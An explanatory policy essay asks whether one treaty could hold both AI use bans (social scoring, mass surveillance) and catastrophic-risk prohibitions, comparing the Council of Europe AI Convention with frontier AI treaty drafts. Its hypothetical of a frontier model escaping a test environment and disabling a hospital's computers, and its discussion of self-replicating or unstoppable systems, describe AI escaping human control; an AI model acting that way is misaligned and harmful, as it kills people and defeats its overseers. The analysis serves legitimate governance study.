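# Can one international AI treaty hold both human rights bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions?

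## Two kinds of AI prohibition and the proposal to join them

International AI prohibitions, which diplomats and campaigners often call "red lines", are rules by which states would agree to forbid anyone under their authority to do certain things with artificial intelligence. The proposals are of two kinds. Use bans forbid applying AI for a stated purpose, such as social scoring or mass surveillance, whatever system is used. Catastrophic-risk prohibitions forbid developing, releasing or running AI that could cause mass casualties or escape human control. Since September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil society organisations, has listed both kinds together and asked governments for an agreement. Whether a single treaty could cover both, or each kind needs its own, depends on how treaties work as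 much as on AI.

### Examples of each kind

Social scoring means grading people on their conduct, often by pooling records from unrelated parts of their lives, and treating them better or worse according to the grade. Mass surveillance means watching a whole population instead of particular suspects. A ban on either protects the people who would be graded or watched, and it restrains whoever runs the system, such as a police force, a welfare office or a company. The ban applies when the system is used, regardless of how advanced the software is. A city could break such a ban with ordinary technology by checking every face on its street cameras against a register of residents.

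Developers sometimes impose limits of this kind on their own customers. According to the Global Call's organisers, in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A contract binds only its parties, and another supplier may accept different terms.

The organisers of the Global Call offer several examples of catastrophic-risk prohibitions. States could forbid the deployment of AI systems that help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. They could forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. They could also forbid the development of any system that its operators cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of it. Such rules protect everyone, including people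 in countries without an AI industry, but restrict only the few companies, and perhaps government laboratories, that train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules have to apply early, because restricting how customers may use a model is too late once a model that can copy itself has escaped.

The table sets the examples side by side. The last column follows the organisers' wording, with "development" read as training and "deployment" as release.

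| Rule | Whom it protects | Whom it restrains | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social scoring | People who would receive a score | Public bodies and companies that run the scheme | Use |
| No mass surveillance | The population under watch | Mainly police and security agencies | Use |
| No AI that passes itself off as human | People who deal with the system | Companies that offer the service | Release and use |
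| No AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction | Everyone | Developers | Release |
| No self-replication without human authorisation | Everyone | Developers | Training and release |
| No system that operators cannot shut down | Everyone | Developers | Training |

Some proposals don't fit neatly into either group. The organisers class a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI as a limit on use, although its purpose is to prevent mass death. Their suggested ban on "superhuman persuasion" is even harder to classify. It would cover systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations at once, so an inspector would have to establish both a capability and a use. Anyone who wanted two separate treaties would have to decide where such bans belong.

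### The texts behind the two lists

Use bans have wider official backing. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." UNESCO's member states adopted the text at the General Conference on 23 November 2021. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the civil society group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the adoption by 193 member states but regretted that the European Commission's draft AI Act had no comparable language on mass surveillance.

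The sentence advises states but does not bind them, so the organisers of the Global Call overstate it when they describe it as a prohibition that all 193 members adopted. Its verb is "should", and in the adopting clause UNESCO's members recommend that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". A government that runs a scoring scheme therefore breaches no legal obligation under the Recommendation. Three days after the adoption, IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the 193 included countries already known for using AI in the sort of surveillance the text advises against.

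The United States was not among the 193 either. It had left UNESCO in 2018 and returned only in 2023, as the 194th member, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. The State Department has since announced another withdrawal, which it said was because UNESCO promotes "divisive social and cultural causes" and admitted Palestine as a member state. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 and was still on course at the start of that month, according to a passing mention in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *US threatens to withhold funding from UN food agency over disputed appointment*. The Recommendation is voluntary, so leaving UNESCO does not release the United States from any legal duty. But it weakens the claim that every government accepts the two bans, because the country with the largest share of leading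 AI developers was outside UNESCO when the members adopted them and will be outside again from January 2027.

Far fewer governments support catastrophic-risk prohibitions. The organisers of the Global Call trace their examples to scientists, especially to the 2024 IDAIS-Beijing statement. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers from China and Western countries. The participants called for several red lines, including limits on AI systems that can replicate or evolve on their own without human oversight. These limits concern a property of the system, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose. The scientists spoke only for themselves and could not commit their governments. Still, agreement between Chinese and American experts has some value because their governments would also have to agree on this subject.

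States and companies have gone a little further on particular points. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to a limit on use, that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the AI Seoul Summit the same year, leading developers promised to set out thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could adequately reduce it. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the organisers concede that these would need harmonising and strengthening.

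### The Global Call and its deadline

The organisers launched the campaign during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed, from both human rights and AI, including Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. The Call lists engineered pandemics and systematic human rights violations in the same sentence as dangers of AI.

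However, the Call doesn't list any prohibitions. The examples are in the campaign's FAQ, where the organisers write that the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They add that red lines could focus either on what AI systems do or on how people use them. So the campaign presents the two kinds together but doesn't insist that one agreement include both.

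Its record since the launch raises a doubt on exactly this point. The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, and they report that the same six subjects came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They take this as a sign that views on what is unacceptable may be converging. Manipulation and the safety of children are certainly human rights matters, but social scoring and mass surveillance, the two bans that UNESCO's text supports, are missing. If the workshops are any guide, the human rights rules that win agreement alongside the catastrophic-risk rules may not be the ones rights advocates have worked on longest.

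The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operating, with robust enforcement, by the same date. Under the organisers' own timetable, the work would only have been starting by then. They hoped to end the year with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching talks on a binding treaty.

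Governments were far from an agreement as the deadline approached. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the organisers had hoped to see red lines defined. The second is due in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, well past the deadline.

On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with the support of 22 political leaders. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight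 of frontier AI models*, 2026).

Two outcomes in November were no more encouraging. Lethal autonomous weapons are on the campaign's list of uses to forbid, and states have discussed them for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Those talks ended on 21 November with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Four days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had both objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Members were this divided over who should host the discussion, which is a much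 smaller question than what to prohibit.

The clearest sign that an operational framework was not expected by New Year came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight.

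### Two positions and who holds them

Supporters of a single treaty with both kinds of rule expect it to have more legitimacy and greater breadth than a treaty on either kind alone. The organisers of the Global Call stand closest to this view. They describe a coherent, binding framework that every state would adopt, with a list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has moved in the same direction by calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The organisers warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views, and Robinson or Hinton could sign the Call and still prefer two treaties.

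The opposing position is that use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions need different members, evidence and institutions, so separate regimes would serve both better. Its holders have mostly shown it in what they choose to draft. Stubb, Støre and the leaders who joined them proposed an institution for frontier models. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, centres on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while most drafters of frontier AI treaties have concentrated on catastrophic risk. These choices show what people have done more than what they believe. A prime minister who signs a statement on frontier models has not rejected a ban on social scoring, and may simply think it belongs in another negotiation.

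### Treaty terms and treaty parts

Comparing the two positions requires five terms from treaty law. A state signs a treaty when its representative puts the state's name to the finished text. Where ratification is to follow, signature signals an intention to join but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's rules. Ratification is the later formal act by which the state accepts those rules as law, often after a vote in its national parliament. A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. A protocol is a further treaty that supplements a convention and that states usually consent to separately. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations.

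The choice between one treaty and several need not be all or nothing, because the two kinds of prohibition may be able to share some parts of a treaty and not others. The parts to examine are these:

- scope: the actors and activities that the rules cover, and the exemptions, above all for national security work
- definitions: the terms that mark off forbidden conduct, by its purpose or by what a system can do
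- verification: the evidence of compliance, and who may collect it
- response to breach: what the other parties may do when a state breaks a rule or withdraws
- membership: which states the treaty cannot do without, and what might persuade them to join
- structure: a single text, or a framework convention that sets general duties and leaves the detailed rules to protocols
- supervision: the body that reviews how the parties behave and develops the rules over time

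## What the Council of Europe AI Convention covers and leaves out

A treaty's rules don't bind anyone its scope clause leaves out, so scope is the first part to examine. States have already negotiated a scope clause for AI, Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Article 3 suits ordinary uses of AI fairly well, but it leaves out much of what a catastrophic-risk prohibition would have to cover. Exactly how much depends on a proviso about testing that nobody has yet had to apply.

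The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Preparatory work had begun in 2019 and drafting in 2022, according to the Council's summary. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended. China did not take part. It could join only after the Convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

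Article 3 begins by covering activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) includes design, model building, testing, release and operation among these activities. The report is an aid to understanding the Convention, not an authoritative interpretation. An AI system that killed thousands of people would plainly interfere with the right to life, so the opening words are broad enough to cover catastrophic risks, but the clauses that follow are much narrower.

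### Public authorities and private companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a ministry's AI system. The drafters understand "public authority" to mean a public body at any level, from municipal to supranational, or a private person who exercises official powers.

Article 3(1)(b) sets a looser rule for companies acting on their own behalf. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' activities, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those other measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any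 time.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a 23 October 2026 copy of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the obligations, through its AI Act, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. Although the EU chose the stricter option, it described its coverage in terms of release and use and did not mention training. The United States, where most leading frontier developers are based, has filed no declaration and need not do so until it ratifies.

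This freedom of choice matters more for frontier AI than for mass surveillance, because the Convention covers police and security agencies directly unless an exemption applies. For the companies that train frontier models, a party could try to meet its obligation by collecting voluntary promises, but a prohibition on dangerous development has to bind developers whether or not they agree to it.

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the opt-in design makes the treaty not especially binding, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. He slightly overstates this, because the treaty binds every party to address private-sector risks and leaves only the means optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, has urged states to ratify the treaty and commit to covering the private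 sector fully, according to the online encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

### National security, defence and research

Article 3(2) allows a party to leave activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" out of the Convention's scope. The exemption is optional, so a state may still apply the Convention to its intelligence services. It depends on the type of activity, so it can cover a company doing security work as well as a government agency.

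The Council of Europe's explanatory report limits the Convention's national security exemption. If a system has both security and civilian purposes, the Convention still covers the civilian ones. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including the human rights treaties that bind the state. A secret surveillance programme that interferes with privacy would therefore normally need a legal basis and have to be necessary and proportionate. But the Convention doesn't define national security interests, so the government that invokes them makes the first judgement about what they include.

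Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention without conditions and gives the parties no choice. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit, so the exclusion predates the AI negotiations. Reiners noted that the treaty would not affect how Israel, a signatory, uses AI to select targets in Gaza. He attributed this to the national security exemption, although the defence exclusion is probably the more direct reason.

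Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers carry out testing or similar activities in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even for exempt research, the parties must exchange information, as appropriate, about significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. Governments could use this provision to warn one another about a dangerous experiment.

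The research exemption is also much weaker once a system is released. The drafters expect a system that becomes available to comply, in principle, in its design and development too. CAIDP describes the Convention as covering the entire lifecycle of AI systems in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). That is broadly right for a product on the market, but most of the lifecycle may be exempt for a model that never leaves the laboratory.

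### Article 16(4) and the missing bans

The Convention does not prohibit social scoring, mass surveillance or any other specific use. The nearest provision, Article 16(4), requires each party to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether they call for a ban or a milder measure. The rule is therefore easiest to avoid for the governments that most need it, because a government that considers its social scoring scheme compatible with these principles does not have to assess whether to ban it.

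The drafters also treat bans as exceptional, advising a party to consider one only where a use poses an unacceptable risk. They suggest that the party examine whether other measures could reduce the risk, and they want any ban to include a review procedure that would allow it to be lifted later. The Council of Europe's summary accordingly lists "red lines" as a "possibility" for national authorities. In the preamble, the signatories oppose using AI for repression, including arbitrary surveillance and censorship, but this creates no separate duty to prohibit anything.

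Negotiators of a combined treaty would therefore have to write its use bans as well as its rules on frontier AI, because they could not take the bans from the Convention. They would also have to reword Article 16(4) to extend it to catastrophic risk. The article concerns "certain uses" of AI, whereas a ban on systems that their operators cannot shut down would apply regardless of intended use.

### A police face-recognition network

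Suppose a city police force connects its street cameras to software that compares every passing face with a watch list. The Convention applies to the force because it is a public authority, and to any company that runs the software on its behalf. The drafters keep ordinary police work in scope, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake.

The state would have to protect the privacy of the people on camera and take measures to assess and reduce the risks to their rights. If the network could significantly affect those rights, the state would also have to ensure that the authorities document how it works and that affected people have enough information to contest decisions based on it. Affected people would also need an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

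Through these duties, the Convention regulates the network but does not prohibit it. The state would have to consider a ban only if it already regarded the network as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Other human rights law might still make the network illegal.

But if the domestic intelligence service searches the same cameras for suspected spies, the state may exclude those searches from the Convention. The Convention still covers ordinary police searches on the same network. An outsider would struggle to tell the two kinds of search apart, because they use the same cameras and software and often only the authorities know whom they are looking for.

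### A frontier model that causes harm during testing

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model but not released it. During a test of its hacking skills, the model escapes the test environment and disables a hospital's computers, and patients die. Whether the Convention covers the test depends on the proviso in Article 3(3). The drafters do not discuss such a case in their comments on the article, so what follows is interpretation.

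There are good grounds for reading the wording to cover the test, because it requires only a "potential" to interfere with human rights. Nobody would have to prove intent or wait for actual harm. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills on a machine with a working internet connection creates that potential. The Council of Europe's explanatory report likewise limits the exemption to tests that "do not pose a potential for interference" with rights.

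The proviso can also be read more narrowly, because it concerns how developers carry out a test. It most obviously fits a trial on real people, such as running face-recognition software on passers-by before launch. A company that had carefully sealed its test environment could argue that its test, as designed, had no potential to harm anyone, even if the model unexpectedly escaped. On that reading, the Convention would cover a test of a dangerous model only if the test was careless.

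The broader reading is more convincing in the hospital case because the deaths are strong evidence that the potential was there. That reading helps less before anything has gone wrong, which is when a prohibition has to work. Training is even harder to cover because it is not testing and may not count as a "similar" activity, but a rule against building a system that its operators can't shut down would have to apply during training.

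It is also unclear when a model becomes "available for use", because the Convention does not define the phrase. If a company's own engineers already rely on the model for their daily work, one could argue that it is available and that the research exemption has ended. But the drafters' list of lifecycle activities pairs making a system available with supplying it, which suggests release to someone else.

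The result also depends on who runs the test, as the table shows for four versions of the case.

| Who runs the test | Clause | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A company, in a reliably sealed environment | 3(3) | Exempt |
| A company, with a live internet connection | 3(3) proviso and 3(1)(b) | Covered, by measures the state chooses |
| A company or agency, to protect national security | 3(2) | The state may leave it out |
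| A defence ministry, for military purposes | 3(4) | Outside the Convention |

Even where the Convention covers the test, it does not forbid the test. It would require the state to adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, and to provide victims with any remedies that the state's international obligations require.

The convention and its explanatory report come closest to a rule on loss of control in the report's comment on human oversight of AI decisions that affect people's rights. Under that comment, oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to its human operator. This is close in substance to the Global Call's example of a ban on systems that operators cannot shut down. But the comment is only guidance on protecting people affected by a decision, and the explanatory report is not binding.

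### Whether a combined treaty could use the same scope

Article 3 supports the case for separate regimes. A catastrophic-risk prohibition must cover private developers, security agencies and military laboratories, including during training and testing. Article 3 gives parties a choice of soft measures for private developers and lets them leave out national security work. It excludes defence and exempts most research before release.

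States had reason to want this flexibility written into the text. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one that lets federal states respect their internal division of powers, so a government could not have signed a stricter treaty and then used a reservation to exclude its security services. Some governments that signed might refuse a treaty without the exemptions.

Supporters of a combined treaty can reply that exempt activities remain subject to other law, as the drafters note for security work, research and defence. If a military laboratory's negligence killed civilians, its state might well have breached its duty to protect life, regardless of Article 3. But other law is a weak substitute for a prohibition. No human rights treaty specifies a kind of AI model that a laboratory may not train, and a finding of breach after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

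Their better reply is that one treaty can have more than one scope clause. The Convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. One of these could apply its own prohibitions to research and security work, while Article 3 continued to govern everything else. That would be easier than amending Article 3, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

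Defence would remain a problem for any new Council of Europe instrument, because the organisation's Statute excludes it. Negotiators at the UN or in a new forum could bargain over defence, though some governments might still want it excluded.

### Many signatures and one ratification

If the exemptions were meant to bring states in, they have so far produced many signatures but few ratifications. Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe (2025) counted 18 signatories when Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in December 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed since.

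The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring the Convention into force on 1 April 2027. No further ratification appeared in news coverage up to early December, though one by a small state could easily go unreported.

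The Convention is not in force, although some websites report that it is or that it had a 2025 date for entry into force. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and France has not signed in its own name. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly lists all three among the states that had ratified and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force.

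According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law". It is hard law because it is a treaty, not a code of ethics. For now it mainly expresses support for a human rights approach, because the institutions it provides for have not started work. Governments improve their reputation by signing, without having to change their domestic law at once. Signing still has some legal effect, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

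Portfolio offers two explanations for the slow pace of ratification. Besides a parliamentary vote, ratification can require consultation between ministries and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states and organisations that have joined the Convention. The Conference would begin to interpret the Convention and monitor its implementation once it was in force.

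Ordinary delay could account for much of the gap. The EU already had its AI Act and still took 20 months to ratify. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the Swiss government, which signed in March 2025, is relying on the Convention for its own approach to AI and is reviewing where its authorities use the technology. But if the main cause is that governments are wary of supervision, they would find a combined treaty harder to accept, because it would require outright prohibitions and remove exemptions for research and security work.

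## What proposed frontier AI treaties prohibit and what they say about rights

Researchers outside government have drafted treaties with the outright prohibitions that the Council of Europe's convention lacks. These drafts would bind both private developers and military laboratories, and would apply while a model is still in training. The three main drafts do not ban social scoring, mass surveillance or similar uses of AI. Two include some protection against abuse of the treaty's own powers, but only the protections for whistleblowers are detailed.

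### The Scher draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. Under Article I, every party would undertake not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

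Waiting for a system to meet that definition would be unsafe, so the working rules limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above 10²⁵. People could keep using models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, but further training of those models above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

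A developer that wanted approval would have to disclose all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the training facility, and either side could refuse. Anyone whose AI chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared workloads to check whether the operator had described them truthfully.

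A party that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council would have to order it by consensus, and because the council would begin with only the United States and China as members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Once an inspection was ordered, the host state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from a member state could search people and vehicles as they left. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

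The draft also limits research, because better training methods would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Article VIII restricts work on such methods and on more efficient AI chips, but permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields, monitor their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

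### Other drafts and proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a shorter draft, goes further in one respect by proposing to ban the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Read literally, this would make it illegal to keep using GPT-4. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed appropriate safeguards. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. The provisions for checking compliance are much weaker than the prohibition. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and would negotiate later about independent inspections and an international agency.

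The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a list of recommended provisions rather than a text in treaty language. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) drew it up in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing earlier proposals. They leave the choice of compute threshold to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries. The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused.

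Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much compute they use. The list also includes on-site inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might conduct these to reduce suspicion between states, but do not design one.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), by Tolga Bilge, which they say would establish a commission and reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory. It would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a limit 25 times as high as the Scher draft's. The campaign group ControlAI also drew up a national bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Private members' bills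 of this kind rarely become law.

Two publications from 2026 repeat the case for prohibition but propose no new treaty language. MIRI's summary condenses the fifteen articles and adds a possible route to adoption. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

### Rights clauses in the three texts

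The table covers the rights that a frontier AI treaty is most likely to affect, and adds use bans in the last row.

| Subject | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy during monitoring | Supervised and logged access to data; inspectors may not remove data; reports should protect individuals' privacy | Preamble supports privacy-preserving methods; no duty | No provision |
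| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, confidential channels, asylum | "Appropriate protections", left to each state | No provision |
| Research and free expression | Limits research, teaching and publishing; exempts specific applications; no free expression clause | No separate limit on research; no free expression clause | No separate limit on research; no free expression clause |
| Due process for developers | Proportionate penalties; researchers may ask what the limits are; no appeal | No provision | Developers may have to argue that a model is safe; no appeal |
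| Benefit sharing | Preamble seeks to preserve access to benefits; no duty to share | Duty to work in good faith towards sharing | No provision, though the authors favour it as an incentive |
| Fundamental rights in general | No provision | An example of what national safeguards should protect | No provision |
| Surveillance or repression with AI | No ban | No ban | No ban |

The Scher draft gives whistleblowers strong protection because satellites and spies may miss a project inside a military base, and someone who works there may be the only source. Parties would have to prevent retaliation, treat gag clauses in contracts as void, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections cover only reports of breaches of the agreement or of serious risks of human extinction. An official who revealed that a ministry was using its records on AI researchers to harass government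 critics would not clearly qualify. Miotti's definition of a whistleblower also includes people who report "unlawful" AI development, such as illegal training on private medical records, but his draft is vague about how they would be protected.

Free expression has much less protection. The Scher draft bars parties from sharing prohibited research or assisting it, including by teaching or publishing. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" rule, which has made information about nuclear weapons secret by default since 1946, and acknowledge that it may be unconstitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from revealing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on free speech.

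The drafters argue for limiting research partly on privacy grounds. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold and within reach of 16 H100s running for about three days. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so the draft limits the freedom of this small group partly to avoid monitoring a much larger one. This is a serious argument for some restriction, but it doesn't explain why the researchers should have no independent appeal against it.

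### A hospital that wants to train a model

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a diagnostic model on patient records, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. Under the Scher draft, it would have to let the Coalition Technical Body's staff see the records, under supervision and with a log of who had access. Inspectors could not remove data from the site. The hospital group might get approval easily, because the body may adopt a presumption in favour of medical technology.

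If the inspectors refused, however, the draft would not oblige them to give reasons, and the hospital would have no right of appeal. Only a state could raise a dispute, and it would have to take it to the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the two governments that sent the inspectors. The draft gives patients no right to know that foreign officials have seen their files.

Under Miotti's draft, by contrast, the hospital would have to show that it followed national safeguards, because its model is above his lower threshold. His examples of such safeguards include rules that protect "fundamental rights", so a state could require the hospital to respect patients' privacy as a condition of training the model. This is the closest any of the three texts comes to a rule about how AI developers affect other people's rights, but it appears only in a list of examples.

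Someone under suspicion would be in a worse position than the hospital. Miotti would require states to report to the UN Security Council any suspected case of a person or group developing highly dangerous AI, with no provision for notice or a hearing. The Scher draft treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation as aiming to create superintelligence. That assumption may be sensible between rival states, but if a state copied it into criminal law, a careless engineer could face the same charge as a deliberate one.

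### Safeguards and separate prohibitions

A treaty on frontier AI could include human rights safeguards on its own powers without banning any uses of AI. For example, it could forbid inspectors from copying patient records. A ban on social scoring also protects human rights, but it limits what a government does to its citizens, whether or not an inspector ever visits.

The drafts need some of these safeguards to work. Few employees will report a secret training run if their government can imprison them for it, and companies and armed forces will resist inspection unless the treaty protects their secrets. This may explain why the Scher draft's confidentiality rules are more precise about secrets than about personal rights. Inspections could go ahead without a right of appeal for the hospital, but parliaments and courts might object to a treaty that denied one.

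Use bans are less necessary, because inspectors can check how a country trains its models whether or not it uses AI to score its citizens. The best argument for use bans is that a ban on mass surveillance could make secret projects easier to detect, since an anonymous reporting channel is of little use to an engineer whose messages and movements the state already records. But a government willing to hide such a project would probably ignore the surveillance ban too, and a reliable offer of asylum would help the engineer more.

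Without use bans, a government could operate a surveillance state within the treaty's limits. A city's face-recognition cameras could comply with the Scher draft because their software needs no prohibited training. Its commentary suggests excluding "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems" from the definition of AI. The commentary reasonably assumes that such systems will not cause human extinction, but they include face-recognition software.

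On a challenge inspection, inspectors may give the Executive Council only information that bears on the agreement. If they found records of a mass surveillance programme at a suspected site, they would have no authority to report it. A combined treaty would need to change this rule, and that change could make governments less willing to admit inspectors.

Scher and colleagues leave some room for use bans outside the agreement. Their illustrative path towards it begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China to avoid using AI for "certain prohibited purposes". The two countries would also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The drafters don't list the other purposes or mention surveillance. They place these promises several stages before any binding limit on training, presumably because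 governments would accept them more readily.

### Why the drafters kept their texts narrow

The drafters omit use bans because they fear loss of control more. Scher and colleagues include mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive these, while they do not think it would survive a superintelligence that escaped human control. They add that a halt would reduce other dangers too, so people who care more about misuse or unemployment could support it without extra clauses. This argument is less persuasive for surveillance, which does not depend on new frontier models.

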